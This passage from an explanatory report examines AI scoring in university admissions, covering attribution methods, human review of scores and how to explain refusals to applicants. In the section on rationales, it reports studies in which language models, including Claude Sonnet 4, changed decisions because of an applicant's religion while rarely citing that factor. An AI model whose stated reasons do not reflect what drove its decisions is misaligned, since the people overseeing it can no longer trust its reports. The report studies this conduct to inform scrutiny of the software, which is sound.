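The average prediction is 25 percent, and an applicant with strong grades and strong letters gets 60 percent, a difference of 35 points. Among applicants with strong grades, the average is 40 percent, so counting grades first gives them 15 points and letters the remaining 20. Counting letters first raises the average from 25 to 35 percent, which gives letters 10 points and grades the other 25. The Shapley value is the average over the two orders, which is 20 points for grades and 15 for letters. With ten features there are more than 3.6 million possible orders, so the software has to take shortcuts.

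GRADE's method would give a different answer for the same applicant. Replacing the grades with other applicants' grades lowers the prediction from 60 to 35 percent, a strength of 25. Replacing the letters lowers it to 40 percent, a strength of 20. These add up to 45 points when there are only 35 to explain, because GRADE's method counts twice the added benefit of having strong grades and strong letters together. Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things, and a reviewer who sees only "grades +25" or "grades +20" can't tell which method produced it.

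### Why attributions disagree

According to *GRANITE* (2026), attribution methods disagree mainly because they differ in how they treat such joint effects and how they treat features that vary together.

Suppose a different model uses grades alone and predicts 60 percent for strong grades and 10 percent for weak ones. In this pool, everyone with strong grades also has strong letters, and everyone with weak grades has weak letters. The average prediction is 35 percent, so the prediction for an applicant with strong grades is 25 points above average. The Shapley method divides those points between grades and letters. One version combines grades and letters freely, including in combinations that no applicant has. Changing the letters never changes the prediction, so this version gives all 25 points to grades. Another version considers only combinations that occur in the pool. Everyone with strong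 letters has a prediction of 60 percent, so this version gives 12.5 points to each. A reviewer could then be told that strong letters raised the score, even though the model never received the letters.

Disagreement like this is common. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of six methods on four benchmarks, in which the typical correlation between two methods' rankings of the features was below 0.5. It argues that many of these conflicts are only apparent, since the methods compute different quantities and it would be odd if they matched. That helps an engineer, who can look up what each method computes, but not a reviewer whose screen just has a bar chart headed "top factors".

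Methods can even disagree on whether a feature helped or hurt. *XALIGN* (2026) compared two ways of calculating Shapley values with LIME, which fits a simple weighted sum to the model's behaviour around one case. The three sometimes disagreed on the direction of a feature's effect as well as its size. Such conflicts are likely to arise where the model has little data, which in admissions would mean applicants with unusual files, whose scores reviewers most need explained.

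Explanations can also change when little else has. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found that grouping ages into bands, much as GRADE did with grades, changed the Shapley attribution for age more than rerunning the software did. Replacing the model can have a larger effect. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) examines models whose predictions are the same but are attributed to different features.

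In the grades-only example, if the vendor swapped in a model that used only letters, every applicant in that pool would keep the same score, but the free-mixing method would now credit the letters with all 25 points. A reviewer who had learned from last year's charts that the score was "mostly about grades" would now be wrong, despite having seen no scores change.

### Reasons written by a language model

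A language model can produce a mark and a paragraph of reasons together. The paragraph is more text from the same model, not a record of the calculation behind the mark, even though it looks like the best kind of explanation. Researchers call stated reasons "faithful" if they reflect what produced the output.

Reading many rationales won't show whether they are faithful. *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'* (2025) tagged the reasons that language models gave for college admission decisions. In their rationales for academically borderline applicants, the models often weighed weak records against signs of disadvantage, such as a fee waiver or being the first in the family to attend college. The tags are useful for describing what the models wrote, which is roughly what a thoughtful reviewer might write. Finding out whether the fee waiver changed the decision would require removing it from the file and running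 the model again.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of this kind on seven models, using résumés, loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications. The researchers created two versions of the same file that differed in one respect and asked the model for a decision on each. When the two decisions differed, they checked whether the model's reasoning cited the change.

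Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. In its reasoning, the same debt-to-income ratio was an insurmountable problem in the first application but was outweighed by good credit in the second. Across 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the responses where the decision flipped. Across the three tasks, other factors that models used without citing them included English proficiency and the formality of the writing, both of which would matter a great deal in an essay score.

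The effects reported for hiring were at most about five percentage points, and about a third of all the effects detected had confidence intervals that included zero. Factors were usually left off the list because the model's output cited them. The seven models are no longer the newest.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence in favour of rationales. Its premise is that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. In the study, 18 models read short descriptions of people, such as patients or employees, and gave a yes-or-no judgment with an explanation. Other models then tried to predict the first model's answer for a slightly different person. Seeing the explanation eliminated between 11 and 37 percent of their errors, and a model's own explanations helped more than ones written by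 a different model. However, between 5 and 15 percent of explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer, with a rate of around 7 percent for the larger commercial models.

The two sets of findings are consistent. A factor that shifts approvals by 3.7 points changes the outcome, on balance, for about one applicant in 27. Rationales that never mention it can still be a good guide to the other 26 decisions. A reviewer who reads hundreds of rationales will probably learn something about how the model tends to mark, but can't tell from the text whether a single applicant's rationale is among the 7 percent that are misleading.

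Some tools break a mark down by criterion, with separate figures for criteria such as grammar and vocabulary. These figures may not be independent of each other, though they look more precise than a paragraph. Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*, took good answers from a Taiwanese English test and made versions that were worse in only one respect. For each criterion, they found which pattern of activity inside a model distinguished the good versions from the damaged ones. They then strengthened that pattern while the model marked an essay.

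If the model had a separate control for grammar, strengthening the grammar pattern should have helped an essay with damaged grammar much more than strengthening the vocabulary pattern did. Across 25 models, the average advantage of the matching pattern was 0.007 of a point, less than 2 percent of the total effect. Scores of "Grammar 3, vocabulary 4" from such a model may be one general impression reported twice. The researchers note that human markers are prone to the same thing. They tested only small models that had not been trained to follow instructions or mark essays, so commercial scoring tools may do better.

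Another approach is to have the model point to the sentences that mattered. *From Scoring to Explanations* (Bueno, Bühler and colleagues, 2026) tests this on transcripts of mathematics lessons, which models rated from 1 to 7 for the quality of the teacher's feedback. Language models picked the ten most influential sentences in each transcript, and the researchers used Shapley values to pick ten for a set of smaller, specially trained models. The two lists typically shared only one or two sentences. The paper concludes that the Shapley lists are more faithful, but its results are mixed. Deleting sentences had the largest average effect when they came from a language model's own list. The lists also explained different models, which might have relied on different sentences.

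A more basic problem is that a score can be worthless even when the explanation of it is accurate. Even the best of these models was off by 0.96 of a point on average, no better than giving every lesson the same middling rating.

An office that wants written rationales can at least make them easier to check by requiring the model to quote the essay before scoring it. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, had five small language models compare pairs of summaries that mostly said the same thing in different words. The models first saw false labels for who or what had written each summary, then the true ones. Under ordinary instructions, they changed their verdicts 76 to 85 percent of the time. When they had to quote their evidence before judging and couldn't change it afterward, they changed their verdicts 5 to 22 percent of the time. The paper gives no confidence intervals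 and didn't test essays, but the method takes little effort, and a reviewer can look for the quotations in the essay.

It's also worth running the model more than once on the same essay. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that a language model can give different answers and explanations for an identical input, and that asking for an explanation can make the answers less accurate. So if a vendor measured the model's accuracy without rationales, the figures may not hold once the office turns rationales on.

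### What a reviewer can say

A reviewer who passes an explanation on to a colleague should claim only what the method that produced it supports. The table uses the invented figures from above.

| The reviewer has | It supports saying | It does not support saying |
|---|---|---|
| A GRADE comment listing the school as a strength | "With other applicants' schools in place of hers, her predicted chance would be 11 points lower on average." | "She went to a strong university." |
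| A Shapley attribution with a stated method and comparison group | "Her grades account for 20 of the 35 points by which she beats the average prediction." | "With weak grades she would have scored 20 points lower." |
| A chart of "top factors" with no stated method | "The software lists grades first." | "Grades mattered most." |
| A language model's rationale with quotations | "The rationale calls this passage vague. I have read it and I agree." | "She got a 3 because the essay was vague." |

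The second row is the easiest to get wrong. A Shapley value divides up the existing prediction; it doesn't show what would happen if a feature changed. In the two-feature model, if an applicant with strong letters had weak grades instead of strong ones, the prediction would drop from 60 to 10 percent, a loss of 50 points rather than 20.

Only the last statement in the middle column includes a judgment about the applicant, and the reviewer had to read the essay to make it. The other statements are about the software. GRADE's process did not always record a judgment like that. A reviewer who checked a low-scoring file and agreed with the score didn't have to enter their own. For many rejected applicants, the only strengths and weaknesses on file may have been those the software listed.

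## Whether human review corrects a score that reviewers do not understand

A university can concede that its admissions staff cannot explain an applicant's score and still argue that this does little harm, because a person makes the decision. When Virginia Tech (2025) announced its essay software, it gave assurance that "qualified and trained admissions professionals" alone would decide whom to admit. Gecker reported that UNC's website made a similar point about its "extensively trained human application evaluators". Both statements imply that a reviewer will notice if the software scores an applicant wrongly.

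### What the claim requires

Correcting a wrong score takes four steps. The reviewer has to read the part of the file that the software misjudged. They have to notice that the score doesn't fit what they read, which is hard if they don't know what it is supposed to measure. They have to trust their own judgment over the software's. The office then has to act on the correction instead of ranking applicants by the original score. If each step happened 80 percent of the time (an invented rate), independently of the others, about 41 percent of wrong scores (0.8⁴) would be corrected.

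Whether reviewers catch a bad score also depends on how much time they have. The University of Michigan's business school spends half an hour on each application, its admissions director said at a conference that Higher Ed Dive covered. Half an hour gives a reviewer a fair chance of noticing that a score is odd, but a GRADE reviewer who gave a low-scoring file a quick check, with no second reader, had much less of a chance.

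Reviewers can also keep a wrong score from doing harm simply by ignoring it. They don't need to understand the score to do this, but the office gains little from a score that reviewers ignore.

### A field experiment with 19,545 applications

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports the best evidence, a randomised experiment during the 2022 regular-decision admissions round at an unnamed, highly selective American university. The university's older screening tool relied heavily on test scores, so it was no longer much use after the university stopped requiring them during the pandemic. The researchers worked with the admissions office on a replacement that predicts admission. Reviewers saw its output as a decile from 1 to 10, with 10 for the highest predicted chance.

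The researchers built two boosted-tree models with the same features, which came from the Common Application and included grades, courses, essays, activities and demographic information. Neither model used SAT or ACT scores, recommendation letters or counselor reports. They trained Model 1 on the 2020–21 decisions and Model 2 on those and the previous year's.

The two models were about equally accurate. For a randomly chosen pair of one admitted and one rejected applicant, from past files not used to train the models, Model 1 would give the admitted applicant the higher probability 86.9 percent of the time and Model 2 87.8 percent. Yet the models put 73.2 percent of the applicants in the experiment in different deciles. Where the deciles differed, the average gap was about two deciles, and differences were most common for applicants in the middle of the pool.

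Equally accurate models can give the same person different scores, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. For example, two models that each make a yes-or-no prediction for 100 people can each be right about 90 of them. If they are wrong about different people, they disagree on 20.

For each applicant, reviewers saw a decile from one of two models, chosen at random, and didn't know which model it came from. Deliberately showing reviewers a score that was too low would have been unethical, but both models' scores were defensible. When the models disagreed, the random choice also determined whether the applicant got the more favourable score.

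That allowed Lee and colleagues to estimate what they call algorithmic sensitivity, which is how much a decision changes when reviewers see a more favourable score for the same applicant:

AS = E[Yᵢ(Hᵢ) − Yᵢ(Lᵢ) | Sᵢ₁ ≠ Sᵢ₂]

Sᵢ₁ and Sᵢ₂ are the deciles that the two models gave applicant i. Hᵢ is the higher of the two and Lᵢ is the lower. Yᵢ(Hᵢ) is 1 if the office would admit the applicant after seeing the higher decile and 0 if it would not, and Yᵢ(Lᵢ) is defined the same way for the lower decile. E is the average over applicants on whom the models disagreed. Nobody can observe both outcomes for one applicant, but random assignment makes the applicants whose higher decile was shown comparable to those whose lower decile was shown. The formula doesn't require knowing who deserved a place.

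| Applicants | Number | Admitted when reviewers saw the higher decile | Admitted when reviewers saw the lower decile | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 gave the higher decile | 7,166 | 4.48% | 4.20% | 0.29 |
| Model 2 gave the higher decile | 7,139 | 4.27% | 3.71% | 0.56 |
| Both groups | 14,305 | 4.38% | 3.96% | 0.42 |

(The differences come from unrounded rates.) The overall estimate is 0.42 percentage points with a standard error of 0.33. A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way:

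0.42 ± 1.96 × 0.33 = 0.42 ± 0.65, or about −0.2 to 1.1 points

The interval includes zero, so the experiment did not detect an effect. Lee and colleagues conclude that which score reviewers saw had little effect on their decisions, and that the data rule out effects larger than about one point.

A difference of one percentage point is not small at a university this selective. The office would admit about 40 of 1,000 applicants shown with the lower decile. If reviewers had seen the higher decile for the same people, the best estimate is that they would have admitted 44, with an interval of 37 to 50. At the upper end, being randomly assigned the model that gave the higher decile would raise an applicant's chance of admission by about a quarter. The experiment shows that reviewers did not follow the score mechanically, but it does not rule out an influence large enough for an applicant to care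 about.

The same is true of the strongest applicants. Lee and colleagues looked separately at 3,561 people who got a 9 or 10 from at least one model and a different decile from the other. They report an average effect of −0.5 points, but the admission rates in their appendix give +0.5, so the reported sign seems to be wrong. The same rates give an interval of roughly −1.4 to 2.4 points. The office admitted about 9 percent of these applicants when reviewers saw the lower decile. Among the demographic groups, the estimate for underrepresented minority applicants is the least precise, at 1.6 points with an interval of about −0.9 to 4.0.

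If reviewers followed the score, a bigger gap between the deciles should have had a bigger effect. In the paper's breakdown by size of gap, the plus and minus signs also don't match the admission rates wherever Model 1 gave the higher decile. Going by the rates, a three-decile gap raised admissions by 2.4 points on average, while a five-decile gap lowered them by 4.3. Chance is a likelier explanation than reviewers rewarding applicants for the smaller gap and penalizing them for the larger, especially since only 462 applicants had a gap of five.

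### What the experiment leaves open

Lee and colleagues varied which of two scores reviewers saw. Reviewers saw a score for every applicant, so the experiment can't show what they would have done without one. It also didn't vary how well reviewers understood the score, so it can't show whether training them would make them better at catching errors.

The researchers acknowledge that two different habits would produce the same result. Reviewers may have given the score very little weight, or they may have given it a lot of weight but treated a 6 and an 8 as much the same. The second habit is a sensible response to a rough score, but it would not protect an applicant whom the software put in the bottom decile by mistake.

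Admission rates rose steadily with the displayed decile. This pattern would appear even if no reviewer looked at the score, because the models learned to predict the office's decisions from much of the same information that reviewers read. Lee and colleagues take the pattern as a sign that the scores were "consequential inputs", which seems too strong an inference.

A more serious limit is that the experiment does not measure whether reviewers correct errors that both models make. Suppose an applicant's grades fell because she was caring for a sick parent, and only her counselor's report explains this. Neither model received counselor reports, so both might put her in decile 3 when a full reading would suggest decile 8. The coin toss then makes no difference to her score, and she contributes nothing to the estimate. The experiment tested whether reviewers pass on the differences between two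 models, but the universities' claim is mainly about faults that any model trained on the same records would have.

The setting probably helped as well. The reviewers were experienced, and the office presented the score as a rough signal for deciding which files to read early or more closely. It never used the score as a cut-off. Lee and colleagues think these conditions may explain the result, though they didn't vary them either. UNC, by contrast, directed readers to its essay score when they were reversing decisions, so the result may not carry over to an office like that.

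### When reviewers defer and when they correct

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, where people stop trusting software after they see it make a mistake, even if it is still more accurate than they are. Researchers have found both in experiments, so an office can't assume its staff will err in one direction.

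*BiasEye* (2024) reports a small study in which nineteen people screened application materials using software that displayed predicted scores. All but two chose to use the predictions. Participants tended to question their own decision when a predicted score was far from theirs, and they trusted the prediction strongly when it was close. This is a poor way to find errors, because a prediction can match a reviewer's score when both are wrong.

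Some participants did resist, for specific reasons. One objected to a predicted score of 2 because the applicant came from a university's experimental class, where a low rank was understandable, and suspected that the model had not accounted for this. Another noticed that the model was sensitive to scores on an English test that the participant mostly disregarded. Both objections depended on some idea of what the model was using, without which a reviewer would see only that the score differed from their own.

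Reviewers also vary in how much they notice unaided. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), five admissions officers rated up to 100 essays, half of them written by AI, on how likely each was to be AI-generated. Most could tell the two kinds apart to some extent, but one gave nearly every essay a 2 on the six-point scale. Detecting AI writing is a different task from catching a bad score, but both involve close reading. If reviewers differ this much, whether a bad score gets corrected depends partly on who reads the file.

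In an experiment outside admissions, Sele and Chugunova (2024, discussed by Lee and colleagues) found that people monitoring an automated system were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate.

Human review had better results in two child-welfare studies cited by Lee and colleagues. Both examined call screeners, who see a computer-generated risk score when deciding which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that screeners were less likely to follow the score when it misestimated the risk, even though an override needed a supervisor's approval. Cheng and colleagues (2022) found that in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the algorithm alone would have produced a 20 percent gap between the rates at which Black and white children were referred for investigation. The screeners' decisions reduced the gap to 9 percent.

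These results are the strongest support for the universities' claim, because the screeners were professionals correcting a real tool in live cases. A smaller gap doesn't prove that each changed decision was right, but the 2020 study examines errors directly. The screeners also used their wider judgment of the case, not just the score. A reviewer who reads the letters has a similar advantage over a model that never received them, but a reviewer who sees only the score and the transcript used to produce it has hardly any.

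Judges in Kentucky widened the racial gap in who stayed in jail before trial when they overrode bail recommendations based on a risk score. Albright (2019) found that they overrode the recommendations in favour of harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants.

Other courtroom evidence looks more like the admissions experiment. Imai and colleagues (2023) analysed a randomised trial of a pretrial risk assessment and found that giving it to judges made little overall difference to their decisions. Unlike the admissions experiment, that trial varied whether the decision-maker saw an assessment at all. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that risk scores influenced felony sentences in Virginia, but that judges still showed leniency to young defendants with high scores and used the scores less over time.

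Experts can depart from a score, and often do. Whether this improves decisions depends on whether they have relevant information that the software lacks, and on whether their own judgment has the same faults as the score or worse ones. Unaided human judgment can also be opaque. For example, nobody could find the reasons for the Kentucky judges' overrides in a formula. This doesn't support the claim that human review catches errors, because if reviewers' reasons are as obscure as the basis for the score, an office has no good way to tell whether an override fixed a mistake or introduced one.

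### Whether explanations help

Giving reviewers an explanation with each score would improve decisions only if it led them to accept good scores more often, reject bad ones more often, or both. In most experiments, explanations only made people more likely to accept scores.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge the prices of used cars with advice from software that combined photographs and specifications. Written explanations made people more likely to follow the advice, whether it was right or wrong. Decisions still improved overall, because the advice was right 75 percent of the time.

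That gain would be hard to verify in admissions, because many offices don't know how often their essay score is right. If it is right far less often than 75 percent of the time, reviewers who accept it more often could make worse decisions.

Mishra and colleagues also showed some participants the software's separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications. People followed the advice more when the two verdicts agreed, and did nothing different when they conflicted. They treated agreement as evidence that the advice was right, even though the researchers had made the advice right equally often in both cases. Reviewers will probably do the same if an admissions office shows them two marks side by side.

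Earlier research supports this. Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved people's performance, but adding explanations did not improve it further. They also cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the person or the AI alone.

Explanations make people more trusting. In the loan-approval task in *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), average trust was 2.98 without explanations and 4.22 with interactive ones. Explanations affected novices most, while experts adjusted their trust to the quality of the system. The finding about experts is encouraging for offices with long-serving staff, but many large universities rely on part-time or seasonal readers.

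Experts can also misplace their trust in software. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), specialists marked brief awakenings in recordings of patients' sleep. Their confidence averaged 8.4 in their own marking, 7.3 in the software when it offered no explanation, and 8.8 when it did, so they trusted the explained version slightly more than themselves. According to the study, one participant's trust was misplaced, and that participant performed below par.

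There is some contrary evidence. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), which reports an experiment on tutoring, cites an earlier study in which causal explanations helped people recognise that the software was unreliable when it was wrong. Mishra and colleagues mention another in which inconsistencies within an explanation made people rely less on incorrect answers in particular. In both cases, the explanation seems to have given people something they could recognise as wrong, which a bar chart headed "top factors" rarely does.

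Reviewers also need a reason to check the evidence. *Show me the evidence* (2026) studied fact-checking with an AI that supplied a verdict, an explanation and the underlying evidence. Participants who trusted the AI more were more likely to agree with it and to use its explanation, while those who trusted it less turned to the evidence. One said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". These correlations suggest that an explanation can take the place of checking, but they don't show that making reviewers suspicious would make them more accurate. Even quotations in a rationale help only if the reviewer then opens the essay.

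### Virginia Tech's two-point rule

Virginia Tech uses differences between marks to find possible errors, rather than relying on reviewers alone to notice them. Its applicants write four short answers. Two people used to mark each answer on a 12-point scale, and a third read it if their marks differed by more than four points. Now one person and the software each give a mark, and another person reads the answer if the marks differ by more than two points.

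Virginia Tech describes the software's mark as a check on the human mark, with no weight of its own. Its FAQ says the software is designed to "confirm, not replace" the reader's score. This probably means that the human mark stands when the two marks are within two points. Neither the FAQ nor the announcement explains how the office sets the final mark after the extra reading. It might use the new reader's mark, average the two human marks, or include the software's mark as well, in which case the software's mark would count for those essays.

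The rule detects disagreement, which only sometimes indicates error. Suppose that only human marks count and that an essay deserves an 8, meaning a careful panel would agree on that mark.

| Human mark | Software's mark | Gap | Extra reading? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 4 | Yes | The office has a chance to correct the reader |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | Yes | The office spends two minutes on an essay that was already marked correctly |
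| 6 | 8 | 2 | No | The essay keeps a mark that is two points too low |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | No | The essay keeps a mark that is three points too low |
| 8 | 6 | 2 | No | The mark is right, but nobody notices the software's error |

The fourth row is the most troubling. According to Gecker, the software learned from past applicants' essays and the scoring rubric. If earlier readers undervalued a certain way of writing, the software may well undervalue it too, and so may this year's readers. The software's scores would then closely match the readers' scores, and the office would have what looks like confirmation that the software is right.

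The last row shows why a consistent error of two points never triggers an extra reading when the human mark is right. Suppose the software gives every essay by applicants from one region two points too few. If a reader correctly gives one of these essays 8, the software gives it 6. An extra reading requires a gap of more than two points, so none of these essays gets one, however many the office processes.

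If only human marks count, that error doesn't directly lower anyone's mark, but it does distort the check. Suppose an essay deserves an 8. If the software scores it accurately, it gets an extra reading when the human gives it 5 or less, or 11 or more. If the software gives the same essay a 6, it gets an extra reading when the human gives it 3 or less, or 9 or more. A reader who is one point too generous to these applicants therefore triggers an extra reading, while a reader who is four points too harsh does not. If the extra readings correct the marks, they will mostly take points away from these applicants.

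If the office averaged the human and software marks instead, the same error would lower each applicant's score by one point per essay, or four points out of 48.

Errors of this size do occur. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) compared human and AI marks for physics essays. The human average was 66.3, while the AI's was 52.4 without a mark scheme and 53.6 with one. If the marks are out of 100, that gap of about 13 or 14 equals roughly 1.6 points on a 12-point scale, which is under Virginia Tech's threshold. The gap varied between essays, so some would have exceeded it. Giving the AI five marked examples raised its average to 64.0 but also narrowed its marks to a smaller range than the human marks. Virginia Tech says it tested its own software rigorously for accuracy and fairness. Training on past essays should prevent such a large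 mismatch across the whole pool, but it gives less assurance about a small group whose essays are unlike the rest.

General evidence that software and human raters agree doesn't settle whether human review corrects a score. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 65 studies and found that agreement was generally moderate to good. But some measures of agreement don't detect constant errors. If the software always gave exactly two points less than the human, their marks would still correlate perfectly.

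The order of marking also matters. Suppose the software wrongly gives a 4 to an essay that deserves an 8. A reader who marks the essay without seeing the software's score gives it an 8, and the gap of four leads to an extra reading. A reader who sees the 4 first and moves halfway towards it gives a 6. The gap is now two, so nobody reads the essay again and the 6 stands. The software's score has lowered the result even though it formally doesn't count towards it. Virginia Tech doesn't say in its announcement or FAQ whether readers mark first, and an office that copies the rule should require them to.

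The new rule has advantages over the old one. Previously, two human readers could differ by four points without anyone rechecking the essay. The second readers whom the software replaced were also not career admissions staff. In the interview *Humans And AI Collaborate To Review College Admission Essays*, Juan Espinoza, who runs enrollment at Virginia Tech, says they were 200 to 300 trained volunteers from the university's faculty and staff. The essays are at most 120 words long, so the two minutes a reader spends on each, on average, is enough to read it properly. If the software's errors are mostly random, a threshold of two points will catch many human slips that a threshold of four would have missed.

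Espinoza told Gecker that the AI "is consistent" and, unlike people, doesn't get tired or have a bad day. That consistency is a good defence against random errors, but the rule is least effective when the AI makes the same error consistently.

He also estimated that the software would save at least 8,000 hours. With 57,622 applicants, four essays each and two minutes per essay, one human reading takes about 7,700 hours. He therefore appears to have assumed that the software replaces a whole reading and that the extra readings take no more time than third readers used to spend. If one essay in ten needed an extra reading (a hypothetical rate), those readings would take about 770 hours.

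For another 77 hours or so, the office could have a second person mark a random 1 percent of the essays on which the reader and the software agreed, without seeing either mark. Those are the essays that the present rule never sends back, and they are where a shared error would be. (Whether a check like Virginia Tech's counts as meaningful human involvement in law is a separate question, which comes up when an applicant challenges a decision.)

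## Telling an applicant why they were turned down

A refused applicant who asks the admissions office why may want to know how the office makes its decisions, why the software gave their application a particular score, or why the office refused them. An honest answer to one of these questions can be mistaken for an answer to another. If an applicant asks why they were refused and a reviewer replies that their score was in the fourth decile, the applicant will assume that the score was the reason.

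### What a reviewer with only a decile can say

A reviewer might see a score of 4 out of 10, then read the file and recommend refusal.

If the applicant asks how the process works, the reviewer can say that software put the application in a decile, and that the reviewer saw the decile, read the essays and made a recommendation. Unless somebody has told them, the reviewer can't say what the software was predicting or what the office did with the recommendation. This is the easiest of the three questions for an office to answer, because the answer is the same for every applicant and the office only has to write it once.

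If the applicant asks why they got a 4, the reviewer knows only that the software ranked them above roughly 30 percent of some group and below roughly 60 percent of it. Even the group may be unclear. GRADE, for example, ranked people against past applicants as well as current ones. The reviewer has seen the applicant's grades, so it may be fair to say they were a little low, but the reviewer can only guess whether they explain the decile score.

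If an applicant asks why they were refused, the reviewer can give the reasons for their own recommendation, which may be the most helpful thing anyone in the office can offer. But the office may have had other reasons. In January 2023, UNC's admissions office needed to move hundreds of North Carolina residents out of its admit pool to meet its numbers. A reviewer who had recommended one of those applicants would have had notes full of reasons to admit them. It is therefore safer for a reviewer to check what happened to the file after their review before replying, and to write "I recommended refusal because…" rather than "we refused you because…".

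### One refusal explained in three ways

Suppose a course has 600 applicants and 100 places. It scores everyone with the simple model used earlier, 0.6 × grades + 0.4 × essay, with both marked out of 10. To keep the arithmetic simple, it offers places strictly in order of score. One applicant has 7 for grades and 6 for her essay:

0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 6 = 6.6

She comes 131st. The applicant in 100th place scored 6.9. The table gives three explanations that the office could send her.

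| Version | What the office writes | Is it true? | Is it useful? | Can she act on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic letter | "We had many more strong applicants than places." | Yes, and equally true for nearly everyone refused | Hardly | No |
| Attribution list | "Compared with the average applicant: grades +0.6, essay −0.2." | Yes, about the score | Somewhat, but it may mislead her about her main weakness | Not without knowing how far short she fell |
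| Counterfactual explanation | "With 7 for your essay instead of 6, you would have scored 7.0. The lowest successful score was 6.9." | Yes, about this year's scores | Yes | Partly, if she can apply again and finds out what earns a 7 |

The generic letter's one merit is that it doesn't lead the applicant to fix the wrong thing. But adding "after careful consideration" can easily make it false, because many of GRADE's low-scoring applicants got only a quick check.

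The attribution list (an account of how much each feature raised or lowered her score) compares her with the average applicant, who in this example has 6 for grades and 6.5 for the essay. Her grades added 0.6 × (7 − 6) = 0.6 to her score, and her essay lowered it by 0.4 × (6.5 − 6) = 0.2. She would naturally conclude that her grades were fine and her essay was the problem. But suppose the successful applicants averaged 8.5 for grades and 7 for the essay. Compared with them, her grades lowered her score by 0.6 × (8.5 − 7) = 0.9 and her essay by 0.4 × (7 − 6) = 0.4, so her grades were the bigger problem. Both lists are correct, but the comparison with successful applicants is closer to what she wants to know. An office that buys its software may get whichever comparison the vendor chose.

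A counterfactual explanation is a statement of what would have had to be different for the outcome to change. Software can search for one by looking for the smallest change to the applicant's file that gets the score over the cut-off:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) > t

Here x is the real file, x′ is the altered one, f is the scoring model, t is the cut-off and d measures how different the two files are. If f is a weighted sum, the required change can be calculated without a search. She was 0.3 short, so if only one feature changes, it must rise by more than 0.3 divided by its weight, which is 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5 for grades or 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75 for the essay. She needed slightly more than 7.5 for grades or slightly more than 6.75 for the essay. If essays get only whole marks, she needed a 7 for the essay.

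This kind of explanation is attractive because she doesn't have to understand the model, and the same method works even when the model is too complicated for anyone to describe, as long as somebody can run it on altered files. But there are usually many possible counterfactuals, and the choice of distance measure d determines which one she receives. Measured in marks, the smallest change is to her grades. She can't change those because she has already finished school, but she could write another essay. A careless search might even produce a counterfactual in which she went to a different school.

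An office should usually limit the search to things that applicants can change, but this can hide what mattered most. In the earlier GRADE calculation, the record of five past applicants from the same small college roughly doubled someone's predicted chance of admission. If an applicant was turned down because of a feature like that, advice about her essay would be true and might help her next time, but it would leave out what she had the best reason to complain about. The office should also be ready to tell her about influential features that she couldn't have changed.

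Telling an applicant to "get a 7" isn't really advice until someone explains the difference between a 6 and a 7. If software gave the mark, a reviewer who knows only the number can't explain it. A reviewer who has read the essay can at least tell the applicant, for example, that the second half repeats the first, as long as they present this as their own view and not as the reason for the mark.

### Why a higher mark might not have admitted her

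The counterfactual in the table is about her score. "You would have been admitted with a 7" is a stronger claim, because admission also depends on the other applicants. Dong, Garg and Dean, in *Capacity Constraints Make Admissions Processes Less Predictable*, point out that conventional machine learning treats decisions as independent of one another, while selective admissions decisions aren't. A course with 100 places can't admit a 101st applicant, however good, whereas a spam filter can let through every genuine message.

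The stronger claim happens to be true in this example if only her essay mark changes, because her 7.0 would beat the 6.9 of the applicant in 100th place, who would lose the place to her. But suppose 40 refused applicants, including her, were less than 0.4 short of the cut-off. An extra essay mark adds 0.4 to a score, so the office could truthfully tell each of them that one more mark would have got them in. If all 40 had earned that mark, however, 140 people would have had at least 6.9 and 40 of them would still have missed out. If all 600 essays had earned one more mark, she would have scored 7.0 and still come 131st.

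The applicant is probably most interested in next year, and the claim is even weaker for that year. Suppose applications rise by 10 percent, from 600 to 660, while the spread of scores stays the same and the course still has 100 places. The course can then admit only the top 15 percent of applicants instead of 17 percent, so the new cut-off is roughly the score that earned 91st place this year. If that score was 7.1, an applicant who raised hers to 7.0, as the office advised, would be refused again.

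Many offices also divide their places between groups. For instance, UNC's January 2023 targets differed for North Carolina residents and global applicants. A higher score helps only if it moves an applicant past someone competing for the same places.

Holistic review may have no cut-off, so to say what would have admitted an applicant, the office has to predict how its own committee would have reacted to a different file. In the field experiment by Lee and colleagues, the best estimate was that showing reviewers the higher decile led to only about four extra admissions for every 1,000 applicants. If that university had told every rejected applicant whose reviewers saw the lower decile that the higher one would have got them in, it would have been wrong nearly every time.

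For the simple course in the example, the office could truthfully write: "We had 600 applicants and offered places to 100. Your score of 6.6 put you 131st, and the lowest successful score was 6.9. One more mark for your essay would have put you above that. Next year's applicants will be different, so we can't promise that the same score would earn a place." An office that uses holistic review could replace the sentence about the essay mark with the reviewer's reasons, after checking that the final decision was based on them.

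### What the GDPR gives an applicant

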